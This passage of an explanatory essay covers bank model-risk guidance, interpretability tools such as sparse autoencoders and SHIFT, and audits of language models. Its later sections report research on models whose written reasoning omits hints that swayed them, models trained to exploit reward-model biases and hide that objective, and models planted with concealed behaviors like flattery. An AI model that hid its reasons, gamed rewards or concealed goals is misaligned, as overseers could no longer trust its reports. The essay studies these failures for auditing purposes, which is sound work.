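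The agencies also recommend comparing a model's outputs with what happened, and monitoring the model as clients and market conditions change. Monitoring should show whether an applicant's browser stops predicting repayment once applicants learn that the model uses it. The agencies want all of this done by reviewers with enough expertise, independence and standing in the bank to get a model changed.

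Interpretability appears only once in this discussion of how to validate a model. The agencies write that evaluating theoretical construction may be important for some models, while "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for others. They do not define interpretability measures, recommend a particular one or require anyone to be able to simulate a model.

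The two options are also not interchangeable. Benchmarking means comparing a model with other models, and models trained on the same records can share a fault. Two of the pneumonia models shared the asthma pattern, so a reviewer could have found it by reading either model but not by comparing their predictions.

The agencies dropped the phrase about checking intuition, but reviewers should still consider whether results are reasonable and appropriate. The agencies also note that business managers may question a model's methods or assumptions when its outcomes are unexpected, so someone could still object to the browser as a feature. But unlike state insurance commissioners reviewing rates, the agencies do not ask for a plausible reason for each feature.

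The guidance also defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, which leads reviewers to focus mostly on validity. A bank loses money if the browser pattern is a fluke, but it may lose nothing if the pattern is real and unfair to people who can't install a browser. In that case, a reviewer who follows the guidance closely has little reason to object.

### How much the guidance binds banks

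The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks that use many complex models. The 2011 text stated no asset threshold, according to a comparison by the consultancy Management Solutions (2026).

It is unclear whether the invented score would count as a model. The agencies define a model as a "complex quantitative method" and exclude simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet calculations. Adding up three features is simple arithmetic, although the point values came from statistical training. A bank wanting to avoid a review could argue that a score anyone can work out by hand is too simple to need one. The browser would then go unreviewed because the formula is so clear.

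The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism just for ignoring it. According to a footnote, supervisors may still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. A supervisor who finds that nobody at a bank can explain a large credit model must therefore connect this to such a violation or practice before acting.

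In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, the OCC also rescinded its 1997 guidance for examiners on credit-scoring models, including an appendix on safety and compliance.

### Generative models and the November framework

The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from the new guidance, calling these models novel and rapidly evolving. Generative models produce text or other content, and agentic models carry out tasks with some independence. The guidance still covers other machine-learning models, such as a neural network that predicts default. Banks should use their existing risk management to decide what controls are appropriate for the excluded systems.

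In the April bulletin, the OCC announced that the agencies would soon issue a request for information, which collects comments but imposes no rules, on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. The request was still only planned on June 12, when CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported that examiners had begun asking banks to map out how they use AI in lending and other higher-risk areas. The FDIC has separately asked for comments on its examinations of banks' information technology, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), which reviews the regulatory background as of November, lists no request on AI models.

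By then the OCC had given its examiners a framework for evaluating banks' use of AI, *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on November 4. The title follows an executive order from the autumn of 2026, under which federal agencies now call artificial intelligence "super intelligence". The framework concentrates on generative and agentic systems and creates no new requirements for banks.

Examiners can use it to sort each use of AI into one of four tiers of risk. Real-time credit decisions belong in the highest tier, and underwriting with AI assistance belongs in the one below. Explainability is one of seven factors examiners consider. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), it depends on whether someone can trace an output to a rationale sufficient for legal obligations such as the notice to a refused applicant.

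This definition ties explainability back to Regulation B, where naming the feature is enough. A bank that can reliably trace a refusal to "type of web browser" could do well on this factor even if nobody there knows why browsers matter. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, makes the broader complaint that the framework ignores the fair-lending risks of algorithms denying credit without clear reasons (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026).

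The framework sets a stricter standard for human review. According to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* (2026), a reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or change what a system does, and clicking a button to approve its output may not count. To meet that standard, a loan officer reviewing a refusal based on the applicant's browser would need to know how well browsers predict repayment among the bank's current applicants, as well as which feature led to the refusal. The officer would also need permission to approve the loan anyway.

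## Neural networks whose features have no ready meaning

A loan officer can ask how well browsers predict repayment only because the score has a feature called "browser". Someone at the lender chose that feature, decided how to measure it and named it. In a footnote, Selbst and Barocas acknowledge that some models learn their own features, which may have no equivalent in human thought. They set this problem aside because most models used to decide on credit and similar opportunities have features handcrafted by experts, such as length of employment.

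Suppose the lender now asks applicants to write a letter about themselves and has a neural network read it. The network turns each letter into thousands of numbers, none labeled "missed payments" or "browser". It may have learned to recognize people who type on a phone, or people who grew up speaking another language. Until somebody identifies such a feature, nobody can ask whether it predicts repayment or whether the lender is allowed to use it.

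The mug-shot researchers investigated their network's learned features by altering faces and asking people what had changed. Another approach is to look for the features inside the network.

### Splitting a network's activity into features

At each stage of its calculation, a neural network represents a text as a long list of numbers called activations. Each number belongs to one neuron. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, and people can rarely say what a given neuron means.

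Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, therefore used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few learned features:

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*v*₁ + *f*₂*v*₂ + ...

Here *x* is the list of activations and *b* is a constant. Each *v* is a fixed pattern of activations that represents one feature, and each *f* is the strength of that feature in the current text. Training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing *x* accurately and penalizes the sum of the *f* values, so most of them tend to be zero.

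A made-up network with two neurons shows why the penalty helps. Suppose the pattern for medical words is (1, 0), the pattern for university words is (0, 1) and the pattern for female pronouns is (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron is active for both medical words and female pronouns, so its activation alone can't distinguish them. If the two neurons' activations on some text are (1.2, 1.6), the autoencoder could represent them as 1.2 of medicine plus 1.6 of universities, which totals 2.8, or as 2 of female pronouns, which totals 2. Both reproduce the activations exactly, but the penalty is smaller for the second.

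Marks and colleagues gave their autoencoders 64 times as many features as there were neurons. People hired online rated these features as significantly more interpretable than neurons. But the autoencoders missed 1 to 15 percent of the variance in the original activations, and nobody can interpret the part they missed.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues used these features to repair a model with a procedure they call SHIFT. They built a classifier on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and trained it to tell professors from nurses by their short professional biographies. In the training set, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. The classifier could therefore label every biography correctly by recognizing gender, and testing it on held-out biographies with the same pattern would not have exposed this.

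SHIFT first finds the features that matter to the classifier's answers. One could measure a feature's effect by setting its strength to zero and running the classifier again, but with so many features this would take too long. The researchers instead estimated the effect from the slope, the rate at which the output changes with the feature's strength. For example, if the log probability of the right answer rises by 0.3 for each unit of a feature, and the feature has a strength of 2, setting it to zero should lower the log probability by about 0.6. Because the slope can change as the strength falls, they calculated it at ten points between the feature's full strength and zero.

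This left 67 features. A person then examined each one by reading the passages from a large collection of general text that activated it most strongly, and by looking at which words became more or less likely without it. The researchers judged 55 irrelevant to the task, including some that promoted language associated with women in biographies of women. They switched off all 55 and, as an optional last step, trained the classifier a little more on the original biographies.

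They tested the result on a balanced set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

| Classifier | Correct profession | Answers that match gender | Correct profession, worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After switching off 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
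| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

A classifier that ignored gender would score about 50 percent in the middle column. SHIFT came close to that, and its final accuracy matched that of a classifier trained on balanced data, though SHIFT never used such data. The same procedure was unworkable with neurons, because almost none of them had a meaning that a person could judge.

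SHIFT doesn't require anyone to suspect gender in advance, which would be a big advantage over the post-hoc explanations that are useful mainly for confirming suspicions. But the researchers had planted the flaw and knew what it was when they read the features. A stricter test would use readers who had not been told about the flaw. Reading the features of a much larger model may also be less manageable than reading these 67.

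The procedure also depends on what the reader counts as irrelevant. Outside the experiment, most nurses are women, so gender is valid evidence about whether someone is a nurse, and a classifier that used it might do better on ordinary biographies. Marks and colleagues write that unintended signals are a problem because they are unintended, not because they predict too poorly. So the person who switches off a gender feature may be judging whether its use is acceptable, which is possible only because the feature now has a name.

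### Forcing decisions through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model uses concepts that are named from the start. Its developers list concepts that people understand, the network estimates how strongly each one is present, and the final decision uses only those estimates. The lender's developers could list "has a steady job", "mentions debts" and "plans to move". A reviewer could then discuss each concept as if it were an ordinary feature.

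Marks and colleagues adapted this idea for comparison. Their classifier saw only how closely the language model's representation of a biography matched each of a set of concepts. It identified the profession correctly 83.3 percent of the time overall and 67.7 percent of the time in the group where it did worst. That was much better than the original classifier but worse than SHIFT, even when SHIFT was used without the further training.

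Its answers still matched gender 60.1 percent of the time. One possible reason is that the network has to estimate the concepts, and its estimates can carry other information. If the network gives women a slightly higher value for "works with patients" than men who do the same work, that value also carries information about gender. A reviewer who approved the list of concepts would not see this without comparing the estimates for men and women. The bottleneck also limits the model to concepts that somebody thought of, so it would lose useful patterns that have no name, such as the one that reveals a person's sex in a retinal photograph.

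### How far to trust a label

A label for a learned feature can also be wrong. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, describes a label as a hypothesis about what the feature does. It treats a label as weakly supported if the only evidence is selected examples that activate the feature, better supported if the label predicts which new texts will and won't activate it, and better still if the label survives deliberately difficult counterexamples and doesn't fit similar features equally well. By this standard, the individual labels in SHIFT had fairly weak support. The test on balanced biographies is much better evidence, but only about the 55 features as a group.

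One common fault is absorption, which *DECODE* (2026) describes as occurring when a feature seems to track a concept but has arbitrary exceptions, on which a different feature activates instead. Suppose one feature responds to every woman's name except Florence, and another responds to both Florence and nursing history. Someone who switched off the first feature would think the model could no longer use women's names, but Florence would still affect its output. Tests that examine one feature at a time miss this because each feature appears to have a single clear meaning.

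Even a high score on standard tests does not guarantee that an autoencoder's features reflect anything the model learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared normal autoencoders with ones in which some components kept random values throughout training. The partly random versions scored only 3 to 8 percent lower on a test of how well known properties of a text can be detected from five features. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite related work by Heap and others, in which autoencoders applied to randomized language models got similar overall scores to those applied to trained ones in several settings.

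Even a correctly labeled feature may have nothing to do with the decision. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and others in which editing a network's activations changed its answer, but through a route the network did not normally use. Switching off a feature can also fail to show that the network uses it, because a second route may lead to the same answer.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools of this kind help people find the basis for a decision. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by secret rules. Each case listed ten facts, and each rule depended on one to four of them. An automated auditor saw ten of a model's decisions, usually with the output of one tool, and had to predict its decisions in 90 other cases. Some models had learned to give their true reasons,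 some false reasons, and some none.

| What the auditor had besides ten decisions | Models trained to give no reasons | Models trained to give true reasons | Models trained to give false reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Labeled features from a sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Estimates of each fact's effect on the decision | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |

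Zhong and colleagues also tested whether each tool's output could distinguish the facts in a rule from other facts. Slope-based estimates, like those in SHIFT, did this fairly well, with an AUC above 0.79, while the autoencoder's labeled features did no better than chance, at about 0.50. An auditor reading the features might learn that a case mentioned a car's color, but not whether the color affected the decision.

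These were artificial rules in a small model, and the autoencoders may have been at a disadvantage because they were ready-made and had not been retrained on the altered copies. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes and oddities that larger models produced on their own, mostly in real users' conversations. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed change to the user's message, and asked whether the change would alter the other model's behavior. Sparse autoencoders and two other tools for reading activations did not improve its predictions. The tools' output usually included the relevant part of the message and the behavior, but almost never a connection between them. For changes that did alter the behavior, the descriptions from one tool, which describes activations in ordinary sentences, included a cause only 0.6 percent of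 the time.

Changing the message and running the model again was more informative. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. Renaming the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to one in 30, which showed that the original names had caused most of the errors.

Karvonen and colleagues did not let the tools change anything inside the model, because that would have come close to running the experiment they wanted predicted. Their result is therefore consistent with SHIFT, in which researchers switched features off and measured the effect, but it suggests that a list of labeled features is a poor substitute for such an experiment.

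### Reasons that a model writes down

Many language models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. If the lender's model wrote that an applicant had a steady job but owed money to three banks, a loan officer could judge those reasons without knowing anything about activations. The written reasoning helps only if it includes whatever affected the answer.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put hints about the answers into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so readers could not take length as a sign of candor. Models that were further trained with rewards for exploiting the hints mentioned them less than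 2 percent of the time.

According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), the Anthropic researchers concluded that reading a model's reasoning can reveal undesired behavior but cannot rule it out. For a loan officer, a bad reason in the text would be grounds for concern, but finding only good reasons would prove little.

Young repeated the test on 12 models with public parameters, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. A hint counted as influential if a model switched to the wrong answer that the hint suggested. This happened 10,276 times, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of those cases. Individual models' rates ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent, with no clear relationship to model size.

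DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8 percent of the hints in Young's study, almost twice the earlier figure. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judging was more generous. Scoring the same cases by a second method raised the overall figure from 69.7 to 82.6 percent, so the choice of judge matters. A lender therefore cannot learn from any single number how often a model leaves out its reasons.

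The differences between kinds of hint are more useful:

| Hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Hidden labels on the question give the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by breaking into the answer key | 79.4% |

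Models usually mentioned hints that involved cheating but were more likely to omit ordinary social pressure. An auditor who tested only for cheating would overestimate how often models mention hints.

Which text people see also matters. In a rougher count based on keywords, the models mentioned the hint in their reasoning about 87.5 percent of the time, but in their final answers only 28.6 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in its reasoning 93 percent of the time and never in its answer. An applicant who receives only the final answer could miss a reason that the lender's staff could read.

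A model's reasoning can also mention something without stating that it affected the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter test to 15 models. In one scenario, a user asks about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model has information about the user's politics. The researchers checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to fit the answer to those politics. They also varied whether the information was in the user's message or in tool output, such as emails, and whether it stated the preference or only implied it.

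All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the information came through a tool or when it was only implied. The gap between information in the user's message and information from a tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points. This is a problem for uses like lending, where a model would mostly work from files it looks up and would have to infer things about the applicant.

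In *Pando*, a model's true stated reasons helped auditors more than any other aid. False ones were slightly worse than no help, and auditors who read them were more likely to name facts that had no part in the rule. An auditor cannot tell from the text alone whether a model's stated reasons are true.

### Auditing a model for a hidden objective

Samuel Marks, one of the developers of SHIFT, and others tested in 2025 whether auditors could discover a language model's objective when the model would not reveal it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the exercise. One team secretly trained a model to exploit the known biases of reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. If a reward model mistakenly gives extra points for some irrelevant detail, the trained model will add that detail even though no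 user wants it. The team also trained the model not to reveal this objective.

Other teams then investigated the model without knowing what they were looking for. Collectively, they tested its behavior, examined its internals and analyzed its training data. Several teams identified the objective and the specific biases, relying heavily on samples of the training data. The team without access to the data failed.

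One failure is weak evidence, because that team may have been unlucky or less skilled. But the result makes sense. An odd detail in one answer looks like a quirk, and an auditor who has only the model must guess which of many quirks to pursue. The training data can show what the quirks have in common.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing tools on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or secretly favoring a country, and trained them not to confess. The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the target and then had ten guesses. With chat alone, it found the behavior 35.5 percent of the time. This rose to 58.0 percent with its best tool, which had a third model write many different text openings for the target to continue. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit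 on any type of target.

Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behavior. With its best tool, the auditor succeeded up to 86.6 percent of the time on models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from examples of the behavior, and hardly at all when those models had also received the stronger training against confessing. A behavior that a model picked up by accident might be easier or harder to find than these planted ones, so the percentages are better for comparing tools than for predicting the results of a real audit.

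Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without improving the result of the audit. Sometimes the auditor hardly used the tool, could not separate the useful output from the noise, or failed to work out the right guess from what it saw.

### Right answers for the right reasons

If evaluators can't rely on either a model's features or its written reasoning, they can still design cases in which good and bad reasons lead to different answers. The balanced biographies were such cases for gender, because a classifier that relied on gender would misclassify male nurses. Some philosophers and computer scientists want to do the same for moral questions, where it is harder to say what the good reasons are.

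Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, criticize existing tests for using neat scenarios with the morally relevant facts already highlighted, and for scoring only the verdict. Their own test assesses whether a model can find the relevant facts itself, weigh them, explain why they matter, reach a coherent judgment and notice when it needs more information. For example, a model that approves the right loans could pass an ordinary test, but theirs would also show if it never asked about an applicant's debts.

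In 2026 researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities published a plan for such tests in *Nature*. UAB Reporter (2026), a university news service, describes the plan, drawing on the philosopher Joshua May, who co-wrote it. The researchers distinguish moral performance (giving morally appropriate answers) from moral competence (giving them based on morally relevant considerations). They argue that competence is likely to be the best evidence that a model will keep performing well at scale, for example if hospitals used it to help allocate organs for transplant.

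*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains what some researchers call the facsimile problem, in which a tester may be unable to tell whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. That data includes the standard moral puzzles and published discussions of them. These researchers therefore want new cases that are not in any model's training data, including one about artificial insemination in which a father becomes his own half-brother.

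They also want testers to change one detail at a time. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, so adding that detail should change the model's answer. The day of the week and the format of the question should not affect the answer, although some models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended.

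Because this is outside testing, nobody needs to label a learned feature or trust a written explanation. But someone has to decide which details are relevant and judge the answers. Using a language model as the judge would assume the competence the test is supposed to measure. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) avoids this by checking only whether a model keeps identifying the same moral considerations when testers change details that should not matter.

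Such a check can catch an erratic model but not one that is consistently wrong. The invented credit score would pass easily. A tester could fail it only by deciding beforehand that the browser is a detail like the day of the week, and the lender could reply that the browser is more like the surprise party.

According to the *Nature* plan, a clever test is unlikely to settle every disagreement of this sort, because moral norms vary between cultures and fields. The plan suggests that developing separate tests of moral competence for different cultures may take a global effort.
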